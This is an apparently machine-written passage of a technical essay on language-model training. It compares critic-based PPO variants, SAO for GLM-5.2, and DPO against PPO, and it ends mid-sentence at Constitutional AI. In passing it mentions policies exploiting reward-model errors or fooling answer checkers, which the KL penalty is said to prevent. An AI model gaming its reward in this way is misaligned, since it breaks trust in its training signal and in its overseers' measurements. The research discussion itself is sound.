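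ByteDance published work on both sides of the question within about five weeks in spring 2025. In early March, Yuan, Yue and colleagues blamed the critic for PPO's breakdown on long reasoning in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* They found that the critic started out badly wrong and then, with an ordinary λ, received hardly any signal from the final reward. Their VC-PPO trains the critic before the policy starts to change. It also sets λ to 1 for the critic's training target, so that the critic learns from real outcomes instead of its own guesses, and uses a lower λ for the policy's advantages to reduce noise.

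Later that month a ByteDance team released DAPO, which has no critic. It compares rollouts within a group, as GRPO does, and skips prompts where all rollouts succeed or all fail, because their advantages would be zero. At least four of the five VC-PPO researchers also worked on DAPO, so the two methods did not come from rival groups.

In April came VAPO, which kept VC-PPO's changes and added a λ that depends on the length L of the response:

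λ = 1 − 1 / (αL)

Under this rule, the final outcome has about the same weight at the first token, roughly e^(−1/α), whether the response has 500 tokens or 50,000. VAPO scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 50% for DAPO from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Most of VAPO's score depended on the repairs, and it fell to 11% without the critic's pretraining.

Those numbers are striking for a critic on long reasoning, but other teams have had trouble keeping VAPO stable. When Hou and colleagues ran it with sampling and training in parallel, it collapsed after about 90 steps. They attribute the collapse to how VAPO handles out-of-date rollouts, which is a fault in the policy update, not the critic.

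### Three diagnoses from 2026

The following year, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reported more faults, using a test that any sound method should pass. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve sometimes. Training should bring the success rate close to 100%, so a failure points to a fault in the method rather than to hard problems or a weak model.

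Training with ordinary PPO collapsed. PPO limits the ratio by which a token's probability can change, so a token at 50% can move to 60%, but one at 0.01% can only move to 0.012%. The team replaced this with a limit on the change in the probability itself, which is the same for common and rare tokens. This prevented the collapse when λ was 1, but training became unstable again at λ = 0.99, and the team used that setting to find out what was wrong with the critic.

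Two faults were new. First, the critic could predict impossible rewards, because every reward was either 0 or 1 but nothing kept the critic's output within that range. The team fixed this by passing the output through a function that stays between 0 and 1. Second, the team found that the common practice of rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size was harmful, so they removed it. Once a policy has nearly mastered its problems, the remaining advantages are mostly noise and should shrink towards zero. Rescaling turns advantages of around 0.01 back into values around 1, so the policy keeps making large updates based mostly on noise.

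They also found that a common check on the critic can be misleading. Engineers often track how much of the variation in the critic's training targets is explained by its predictions. When those targets include the critic's own earlier predictions, this figure can rise to almost 100% even if the critic still predicts actual rewards poorly.

The complete recipe (BPCO) also uses VC-PPO's separate λ values and VAPO's length rule. Qi and colleagues compared it with a group method that used 16 rollouts per prompt, with the same total number of rollouts for both. BPCO, with one rollout per prompt, did better on a set of 40,300 mathematics problems. With 30-billion-parameter models, it did better from one starting model and roughly the same from another. On open-ended questions graded against rubrics, it learned faster, but the group method eventually caught up. The comparison does not count the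 memory and computation that the critic uses.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) identified two other faults in the data that critics learn from. The first involves rollouts that hit the length limit before finishing. Many teams leave these out of training because their rewards are unreliable, but this biases the critic. Suppose half of the rollouts for a prompt finish, with an average reward of 0.8, and the other half hit the limit and get 0. The true expected reward is 0.4, but a critic that sees only finished rollouts learns to predict 0.8. A typical finished rollout then has an advantage of zero, so training doesn't encourage the policy to finish. In the paper's coding runs, almost every rollout ended up unfinished, while the average reward among the few finished ones kept improving. The fix is to exclude unfinished rollouts from the policy's updates but keep them in the critic's.

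The other fault comes from prompts with very uneven rewards. Leaving aside a factor for the critic's internal features, the expected squared size of the critic's update on a prompt is

(prediction error)² + variance of the reward

A perfect critic predicts 0.5 both for a prompt that always earns 0.5 and for one that earns 0 or 1 with equal chance. The first prompt produces no updates to the critic, but the second keeps producing large, random ones. As the critic improves, this noise makes up most of its updates. EasyPPO divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards and splits each batch into four smaller updates so that an extreme rollout can distort only one of them.

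EasyPPO's best scores were higher than PPO's by 1.9 points on open-ended coding, 1.5 on AIME 2024 and 3.7 on questions that require web search. The gain in stability was more convincing. In three repeated coding runs, EasyPPO never collapsed, while PPO with only the fix for unfinished rollouts collapsed twice. Most of the other results come from a single run per method.

EasyPPO is weak evidence that longer tasks make a critic worthwhile, though. It needs 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt to estimate how uneven the rewards are, so it spends compute on both a group of rollouts and a critic. The team set λ to 1 and compared their method only with other versions of PPO, not with GRPO, so they showed how to build a better critic but not that a lab should use one.

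Venkatraman and colleagues instead gave the critic extra information. To judge a half-finished Sudoku, a critic has to work out whether the numbers so far fit a valid solution, which means solving much of the puzzle. Labs discard the critic after training, so only the policy has to work without the answer, and the team therefore gave the critic the solved grid. On a programming task, where the model predicts a program's output or finds an input that produces a given output, they gave the critic the other rollouts in the group and their rewards instead.

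With λ = 1, such hints do not change the average direction of training, as long as they do not depend on what the current rollout does next. This condition allows a fixed answer but rules out a grader's verdict on the response in progress.

The critic with hints beat both the plain critic and the group average in every comparison, all of which used a 4-billion-parameter model. The plain critic beat the group average on short reasoning puzzles, but fell slightly behind it on the programming task and did much worse on Sudoku, where the model fills in one cell per turn and a run can reach 32,768 tokens. If task length alone favoured critics, the plain critic should have had its largest advantage over the group average on Sudoku.

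Qi and colleagues also tried giving the critic hints, with mixed results. Showing it the reference answer sped up learning on the large mathematics set but made the policy overfit sooner on the small one. Showing it the grading rubric did not improve the final result.

For labs that already use group averages, *Le Critique* proposes a cautious mixture called TETHER:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average of the other rollouts + ρ × critic's prediction

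Training begins with ρ = 0, so the critic has no influence. After each batch, the method calculates which ρ would have best predicted the rewards and moves ρ gradually towards that value. On Sudoku, this recovered much of the performance lost with the plain critic. Oddly, ρ also rose highest on Sudoku, which suggests that the critic became useful but its early errors had harmed the policy too much. The team gave each method the same number of rollouts but not the same amount of computation, and the critic needed its own processors.

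### Why group comparison stopped fitting GLM-5.2

None of those experiments involved the kind of task that led Z.ai to change its method. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that runs for GLM-5.2 grew so long that the team had to split single attempts into pieces and could no longer easily average across attempts.

Compaction divides the record of a long task. An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when its record of commands, files and error messages nears that limit, the system replaces the older part with a summary and the agent continues from there. In training, each stretch between summaries becomes a separate piece with its own starting text.

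Suppose four attempts to fix the same bug produce one, two, three and seven pieces. GRPO is designed to compare responses to the same prompt, but only the first piece of each attempt begins with the original prompt. The others begin with summaries of different situations, some promising and some nearly hopeless. If every piece received its attempt's advantage, the seven-piece attempt would also supply more than half of the training examples. A critic avoids the problem because it can predict the reward from wherever a piece starts.

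Hou and colleagues give a different reason, which is that a value function lets training use each run as soon as it ends. Agent runs vary enormously in length. If training pauses until a whole batch is finished, many processors sit idle during the slowest runs, so labs continue training while sampling goes on. But a method that compares runs within a group can't use any of them until the last one finishes. If seven runs finish in five minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the policy may have changed many times before it can learn from the first seven.

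They add that some settings never provide a group of responses to compare. When a product learns from its users, each conversation yields one reaction, and developers cannot ask the same person to react to eight versions of it.

Both reasons follow from longer tasks, and they are compatible. Neither requires a critic to be good at locating mistakes, which matters because Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that critics are not. A lab that cannot form a sensible group needs another way to estimate the expected reward, and a mediocre critic may be better than the alternatives. Hou and colleagues tried an obvious alternative that needs little compute, an average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, and it did far worse than the critic.

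They also simulated a user whose taste changes. A judge model rewarded one writing style, then a second, then a third. The policy recovered slowly after each switch when the baseline was a running average of the last 128 rewards, because the average still reflected the old taste. It recovered faster and settled at a higher reward when a critic replaced the running average.

### How SAO trains on single rollouts

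The method behind the switch is Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO). Where the GRPO version in the same experiments fills a batch of 128 with eight rollouts for each of 16 prompts, SAO uses 128 prompts with one rollout each. That exposes the policy to more varied problems, but it also takes away the group average that would have absorbed some of the critic's errors. Most of SAO's design therefore goes into making the critic reliable:

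- **Pretraining.** The critic learns from a large set of rollouts before the policy starts to change. Hou and colleagues found that a poor start was a major bottleneck.
- **Two updates for one.** The critic gets two updates for every update to the policy, because its predictions go out of date whenever the policy changes. With only one, they were clearly less accurate after about 400 steps.
- **Frozen attention layers.** The critic's updates were much larger and more erratic than the policy's, and most of the trouble came from the attention layers, which decide which earlier tokens to draw on. The team froze those layers and trained the expert layers, the parts of the network that process each token afterwards.
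- **Advantages that skip environment text.** An agent's record alternates between what the model wrote and what came back, such as a test report or a web page. The method leaves the second kind out of the calculation.

The last change is a small edit to the GAE formula. Ordinarily, the change in value at the last token of a command would use the critic's prediction at the first token of the computer's reply. The model didn't write the reply, and a prediction at that point adds noise. SAO looks ahead to the model's next action instead:

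δ = r + γ × V(first token of next action) − V(last token of this action)

If the critic predicts 0.6 as the agent finishes a command to run some tests, and 0.9 when the agent starts writing again after seeing them pass, the last token of the command gets a change of +0.3. The tokens of the test report get no advantage. The team found that one value per token worked better than one value per turn, even though one per turn sounds more natural for an agent.

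SAO also inherits GLM-5's use of recorded token probabilities instead of a stored copy of the older policy, because an exact correction for a long rollout would require a series of saved copies. It excludes any token whose current probability differs too much from the recorded one. In the mathematics experiments, the allowed range was 0.7 to 6 times the recorded probability. PPO's usual limit is looser because it blocks only further movement in the direction of the advantage.

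This filter explains much of SAO's success. Without it, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps; with it, GRPO trained steadily and kept pace with SAO for about the first 400 steps. SAO, with its critic, pulled ahead only after that. The critic was therefore more useful in long training runs, which is not quite the same as being more useful for long tasks.

Hou and colleagues ran these comparisons on a 30-billion-parameter model, with rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens, and warn that the results may not hold for shorter rollouts or for work without agents. They report no such comparison for the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. The evidence that the critic helped there is that Z.ai chose it and kept it for GLM-5.3, which used a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

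Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes all of the new model's improvement to post-training, because the base model is unchanged. The score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9, which shows that a recipe with a critic can scale a long way. But Z.ai also expanded the training environments, and nobody has published results for GRPO with the same expansion.

A few other projects fit the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues class *JustRL* (2025), a deliberately simple recipe for a small model, as critic-free, whereas *JustRL-II* (2026) trains a critic to extend small models' reasoning to 128,000 tokens. They also list SWE-2, a coding model that the American company Cognition announced in September 2026, among recent work on critics. But Z.ai itself had trained GLM-5 on agent tasks with group averages only months earlier, and DeepSeek and NVIDIA still used group averages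 in 2026. Labs can evidently train models for agent work without a critic, though they may need one when runs are so long that they have to be split.

### Is the repaired critic the part that labs removed?

A sceptic could say that labs dropped one component and later invented another with the same name, rather than bringing the original back. InstructGPT's critic began as a copy of the reward model, all its layers were trained, and it could output any number. The critics of 2026 have frozen layers, bounded outputs, their own pretraining and sometimes a copy of the answers.

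This objection fails for GLM-5.2, at least under the definition used so far. SAO's critic takes an unfinished rollout and predicts its final reward, as the old critic did. Updating it twice as often or freezing some layers changes how it learns, but not what it takes as input or what it predicts. The objection is harder to dismiss for the critics in *Le Critique* that receive a solved Sudoku grid. InstructGPT's critic had no such input, so if a lab adopted one of these critics, it would count as a return in a changed form.

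A critic can also be much smaller than the policy it guides, as it was in InstructGPT. Liu and colleagues later found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could usefully guide a policy with 8 billion, though not as well as a full-sized critic. Adding a second small critic hardly helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model, saw the same data and made nearly the same predictions. The team then split the rollouts for each prompt between the two critics, so that they learned different things, and averaged their predictions.

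Two critics with 1.7 billion parameters each guided a 14-billion-parameter policy better than PPO's usual full-sized critic. Peak memory fell by 20%, to about GRPO's level, and each training step took around 20 seconds less. This weakens DeepSeekMath's first reason for removing the critic. But the method still needs several rollouts per prompt, so it would not have solved Z.ai's problem with groups.

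The objection casts more doubt on the explanation than on the word "return". If critics came back because researchers repaired them, longer tasks may have mattered less than the view implies. BPCO's repairs helped on single-answer mathematics with responses of at most 24,000 tokens, with no agent, no compaction and no difficulty in forming a group. A lab could have used them in 2024 if anyone had known about them. The plain critic that Venkatraman and colleagues tested did worst on Sudoku, their longest task. Longer runs gave Z.ai a strong reason to stop relying on groups, but did not make the critic more accurate.

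## The view that early tests missed what the removed parts did

Longer runs explain why Z.ai wanted a critic again in 2026, but not why labs that had trained directly on preference pairs went back to reward models and fresh sampling even for tasks as short as answering a question. Another explanation is that some of the removed parts had been necessary from the start, and the first benchmarks were too narrow to show what was lost without them.

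The main case is DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the reward model, the critic and on-policy sampling together, leaving only the preference pairs, the policy and the frozen reference model. In the paper's tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. If those tests missed what the removed parts did, DPO should fall behind PPO on harder tests, and labs that adopted DPO should have restored some of those parts.

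### How DPO does without a reward model

The derivation starts from the objective that InstructGPT used, which is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy could assign any probability to any response, the best policy would have an exact formula:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two responses 50% each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. The products are 1.36 and 0.5, so the best policy gives the responses 73% and 27%.

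Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the rejected one:

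loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

This is the loss that trains a reward model, with the policy's log-ratios in place of the reward model's scores. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

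The derivation depends on three assumptions. The first is that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, which ordinary reward modelling normally assumes too. The other two put DPO at a particular disadvantage:

- **Fit.** The policy must be able to represent the ideal policy. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the proof treats the policy as a table with a free entry for every response. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others.
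- **Coverage.** The pairs must include the kinds of response that the policy might give. Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure samples both responses from the reference model, but they expected most teams to reuse public datasets, which often come from other models. In that case they suggest training the reference model on the preferred responses first, to reduce the mismatch.

### What the first tests covered

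Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, the model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. In the second, the models summarized Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time.

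The third task was dialogue, where the PPO comparison was weak. The team tried a publicly available PPO-trained model but couldn't find settings at which it did better than a base model. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO roughly matched this method.

These tasks did little to test the fit and coverage assumptions. The responses were short, none of the tasks involved writing a program or solving a problem in steps, and the summarisation pairs came from a model trained in a similar way. Rafailov and colleagues did test the summarisers on news articles, where DPO again beat PPO (36% against 26%). They left open how DPO would behave in much larger models and whether it would over-optimise.

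*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes DPO's early win over PPO to a weak reward model, which started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large and had little training. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the film reviews DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward. PPO should not lose under that condition if the training works properly, so the PPO runs were probably not very good.

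### A response that the data never covered

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of what can go wrong when the data do not cover every response. There are three possible responses, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which someone preferred y₁ to y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
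| Policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Call the policy's probabilities for the first two responses a and b. The reference model treats these responses equally, so its probabilities cancel and the DPO loss becomes

loss = log(1 + (b / a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0, whatever a is. The third response does not appear in the formula. A policy that answers y₃ nine times out of ten therefore has the same loss as one that always answers y₁.

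PPO rules out the bad policy because it samples from the policy as it trains. If the policy produced y₃, which has zero probability under the reference model, the KL penalty would be infinite. Xu and colleagues also prove more generally that every policy PPO can find minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO would never produce some of the policies that minimise that loss.

The example shows what the loss allows, but not where training ends up. A real language model also gives every text a nonzero probability. So Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts, eight responses and limited comparisons. For one prompt, DPO raised the probability of a response missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some missing responses too highly, but the KL penalty stopped PPO from exploiting the error.

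More data would fix that problem, but Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can fail even with unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses. In their example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising θ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely.

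Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first has the higher reward, so DPO raises θ to match those comparisons, which also lowers the probability of the best response. With β = 10, θ settles near 0.1, the best response's probability falls from 33% to 30%, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. A separate reward model would learn all three rewards correctly from the same data, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. They report that it consistently beat DPO at matching human preferences on held-out data.

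### The comparisons of 2024

Three large comparisons appeared in 2024, about a year after DPO. The models they used are now old, but the experiments are still useful because each varied something different.

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with a carefully tuned PPO on safety and programming. They also tried iterative DPO, which samples new responses, labels them and trains on the new pairs. The safety models had 7 billion parameters and the programming models had 34 billion.

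| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | Not run | Not run | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

Helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to an existing safety-trained model. APPS and CodeContests are sets of programming problems. The model had five attempts at each APPS problem. For each CodeContests problem, it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

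DPO reached 95.8% for safety only after changes to its starting model and training data. Starting from a model trained on a different, general-purpose dataset, it reached 55.4%. Supervised training on safe responses from the preference dataset raised that to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the model much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% from the original, badly matched starting model.

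The most striking results are in programming, where the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments and solved nothing after one pass through the CodeContests data. These results support training on the policy's current responses, but they are poor evidence for the value of a reward model, because PPO got its rewards from running test cases and iterative DPO on APPS used test cases to choose its pairs. PPO also helped less in smaller models, and with 7 billion parameters it did slightly worse on APPS than supervised training alone.

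PPO also needed considerable tuning. With a small batch size of 64, it cut the introductory APPS score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. (Qi and colleagues later found that normalisation did harm, but their policy had nearly mastered its problems, while this one still failed most of them.) A researcher who tried PPO with the first settings would have had good reason to prefer DPO.

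In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap across a wider range of tests. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO, and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average.

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
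|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Following instructions | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

The early tests mostly measured whether people or GPT-4 liked a response. In following instructions, the skill closest to that, there is almost no gap between models trained with and without the removed parts. The gaps are clearer in coding and reasoning, which the first DPO tests left out. This supports the view that the tests were too narrow, though restoring the removed parts also made models less truthful.

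Neither study could show which of the removed parts mattered, because PPO differs from DPO in several ways at once. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind isolated the effect of sampling in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They used IPO, a method closely related to DPO whose loss works on any set of pairs. They applied the same loss in two versions. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset, while the online version trained on new pairs generated by the current policy and judged by a learned preference model.

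An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced the human labellers, so the team could measure the "true" preference exactly for policies with 770 million parameters. The online version reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with a wide margin on summarisation and helpfulness and a smaller one on harmlessness and general chat. The team plotted win rate against KL divergence, which is an unreliable way to compare methods, but the peak win rates don't depend on that choice. They also tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, which should have favoured offline training.

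They then tested possible reasons for the gap. To check whether online training does better because it sees more varied responses, they trained the offline version on everything an online run had produced, in shuffled order. This hardly helped, except on the chat data. Response pairs from the best online policies didn't help much either, so low-quality data was not the cause. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm, which suggests the responses need to come from a fairly recent version of the policy, but not necessarily the latest.

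They also found that offline policies picked the preferred response from a pair with 60–70% accuracy, while online policies did no better than chance but wrote better responses. The probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell during training, most clearly in the offline runs. When the probability of a dataset's responses falls, the probability of other responses must rise, which is the weakness in Xu and colleagues' example.

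### Why a reward model can help without adding information

Those results are puzzling because the reward model learns from the same pairs that DPO uses. It can lose information about what people prefer but can't add any. Sampling more responses doesn't add any either, since the reward model, not a person, scores them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two-stage method and DPO produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution each time. Any advantage of one method over the other must therefore come from how real training departs from those conditions.

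Their experiments used the summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues and the small open Pythia models. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same model and learned from the same preference pairs. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the team ran DPO on the best and worst. Only the training data differed, but the online version did better by roughly 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when the team reduced the amount of preference data.

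Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. A second pass through the offline data did not close the gap, so extra training was not the reason. Nearly tripling the number of online prompts barely changed the result, so the additional samples did not seem to make the optimisation easier. They also found that an ordinary reward model predicted human preferences on new pairs better than a DPO-trained policy used as a judge, even though both had the same data and almost the same architecture.

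One explanation is that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can judge routes once it learns that those reaching the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, but to walk the maze it must learn the right turn at every junction. Limited data may be enough for the first task and far too little for the second. On this account, a reward model learns the simpler rule, and reinforcement learning then uses computation instead of more human data to find a policy that satisfies it, while DPO has to search through all possible policies directly.

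If this is right, online training's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. When the summaries were two words long, online training gained only about one percentage point. It gained nothing when summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one. A judge would have to know the human-written summary, and any model that knew it could write it out.

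The two-word result has other possible explanations, since summaries that short leave the policy little room to stray from its data. The ROUGE-L result is more convincing. In that test and an earlier one, the pairs came from the policy itself. A round of online training improved the policy when GPT-4o chose the winners, but the gain disappeared when ROUGE-L scores determined them. However, a reward model that cannot learn ROUGE-L would not help any method, so the test doesn't show that simplicity explains all of the gap elsewhere.

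Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a statistical argument. A reward model only needs to score the finished response, but a DPO policy encodes its preferences in the probability of each token, so it must also learn, in effect, how well a response is likely to turn out from any point in the middle. DPO removed the critic, the separate model that estimates this, but the policy still has to learn something much like it from the preference pairs.

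One analysis estimates how much preference data DPO and reward models need in a simplified two-token task where only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error shrinks no faster than about d / n, while a suitable reward model's error shrinks like k log d / n. If 50 out of 1,000 features matter, the ratio is about 1,000 to 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as many comparisons (ignoring constants). The reward-model method that reaches the faster rate isn't practical for large models, and the practical version has a weaker guarantee.

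The theory also predicts when DPO should do better than the two-stage method, and small experiments with a 774-million-parameter model matched those predictions. The two-stage method did better when the reward model was perfect and half of the policy's layers were frozen, while DPO did better when the reward model was restricted and the policy was fully trainable. A lab with a poor reward model may therefore get better results from DPO. Online sampling could not close the gap for DPO when the policy was too limited, so fresh responses are not a substitute for a good reward model.

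### What labs that used DPO put back

Iterative DPO restores much of what the original method removed. The policy generates several responses to each prompt, and a judge, which can be a reward model, another language model or a program, decides which are better. The lab runs DPO on the resulting preference pairs, makes the trained model the new reference model, and repeats. Online DPO does the same for every batch instead of in rounds. Both versions still avoid the critic, but they need sampling and a judge, so they are more complex than the original 2023 DPO.

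Llama 3 came close to this in July 2024, because each round of its training used a reward model to choose among new responses before DPO. The responses came from recent versions of the policy, and the 2024 experiments suggest these are close enough to responses from the current version. Swamy and colleagues' online method, like each of Meta's rounds, sampled in one large batch before training, and it still gained over 10 points. Meta may therefore have kept most of the benefit of sampling without constantly switching between generating responses and updating the policy, as PPO does.

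This only partly supports the view. The recipe shows that a lab with a large budget still found a reward model useful alongside DPO, but Meta had never stopped using one, so it had no removal to reverse.

A misleading early benchmark cannot explain why Ai2 used DPO for the preference stage of Tülu 3. Five months before that release, Ivison and colleagues' comparison, which was largely Ai2's own work and involved Lambert, had found that PPO did better. Since Tülu 3, many labs have turned to learned judges inside reinforcement learning, and DPO has become rare in leading recipes.

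### DPO as good value for small teams

DPO's defenders could reply that a slightly worse method can still be the right choice. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that its low cost lets many more researchers do preference training.

By the memory count used earlier, DPO needs 126 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy and its reference model, half of PPO's total. Because the preference pairs are fixed, a team can calculate the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then unload that model. DPO also avoids the slow step of generating responses during training.

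A small team could often gain more by using DPO and putting the resources it saves into better data. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on fourteen datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a spread of 9.5 points. They tried both DPO and PPO on five datasets. DPO on the best dataset beat PPO on each of the other four, and switching to PPO on the best dataset added 1.2 points. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters added another 0.6.

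PPO also has to be run well to beat DPO, and the large batches that Xu and colleagues recommend take a lot of compute. On introductory APPS problems, their PPO scored 18.0% with a batch of 64 and no advantage normalisation, while iterative DPO scored 34.2%. Normalising the advantages takes almost no extra compute and would have fixed most of that problem, but a team had to know to do it.

This reply is convincing for chat models, where the measured gap was small, but less so for programming, where DPO sometimes seriously harmed performance. Anyone who makes it also accepts the main point, that the missing parts had been useful, and argues only that some teams couldn't afford them.

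### R1-Zero and the return of the supervised stage

The supervised stage is a clearer example of a removed part whose effects a benchmark didn't measure. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without this stage, applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model and using programs to check the answers. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert credits the experiment with showing that large-scale reinforcement learning alone could produce step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek originally reported, in January 2025, that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

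R1-Zero, which was trained without the supervised stage, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages, often within one answer. The main reward didn't discourage this, because a program that checks only the final number gives the same reward for a clear English explanation as for a jumble of English and Chinese. The AIME score didn't measure readability either, so by that score the supervised stage seemed unnecessary.

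For R1, DeepSeek put a small supervised stage back at the start, using thousands of readable worked examples. It also added a reward for keeping to one language. Lambert notes that Mistral's reasoning model, Magistral, used one too. DeepSeek wanted the new stage and the later rounds of training to improve both reasoning and readability. R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, but that result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the supervised stage.

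The supervised stage had always taught the policy to answer in a usable form, so the effect of removing it was fairly predictable. DeepSeek noticed the problem as soon as people read the output, and released R1 together with R1-Zero. But researchers needed new experiments on harder tasks to find out what was missing from DPO.

Other projects suggest that the need for the supervised stage depends on the goal. A research team studying how reasoning develops can tolerate unreadable output more easily than a company with users can. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open replication from February 2025, also skipped this stage and used ordinary PPO with a critic and no KL penalty. In June, OpenThoughts 3 trained a strong 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with only supervised learning, on data drawn from 1.2 million examples.

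Lambert also reports that the KL penalty is "creeping back". Most projects that trained on single-answer mathematics set its coefficient β to zero, because a policy can't easily fool a program that checks answers. Some teams are now restoring a reference term to keep long agent training stable when rollouts are out of date. Lambert's example is Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor. The practice is not universal, since Z.ai's published objective for GLM-5.2 has no such term. Longer tasks explain the penalty's return better than faulty tests do, because there is little sign that the earlier mathematics runs needed it.

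## The view that the work moved elsewhere and never stopped

A lab that removes one part of a training recipe often gives that part's job to another. These jobs include deciding which answers are good, applying that decision to a huge number of rollouts, and estimating what reward to expect. In GRPO, for example, the group average replaces the critic's estimate as the baseline, and in DPO, the log-ratios in the loss replace the reward model's scores. The explanations so far instead treat a removed part as a loss that labs either could tolerate at the time or didn't notice.

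If this view is right, labs always needed the work that the removed components did, and they bring back a specialised component because the substitute has become too expensive or too unreliable.

The view fits much of the record, partly because every recipe has some remaining part that a defender could credit with the removed component's work. A claim that the work moved is testable only if it names the part that now does the work and predicts what will get worse when someone removes that part too.

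### Constitutional AI

Human preference labeling combined several jobs. When Meta collected labels for Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses, following Meta's guidelines. Their choices also kept the reward model up to date. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, so Meta gathered new comparisons with the latest version of the policy before each round of training.

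Anthropic had already separated some of these jobs in December 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgements, guided by about ten written principles. The method has two stages:

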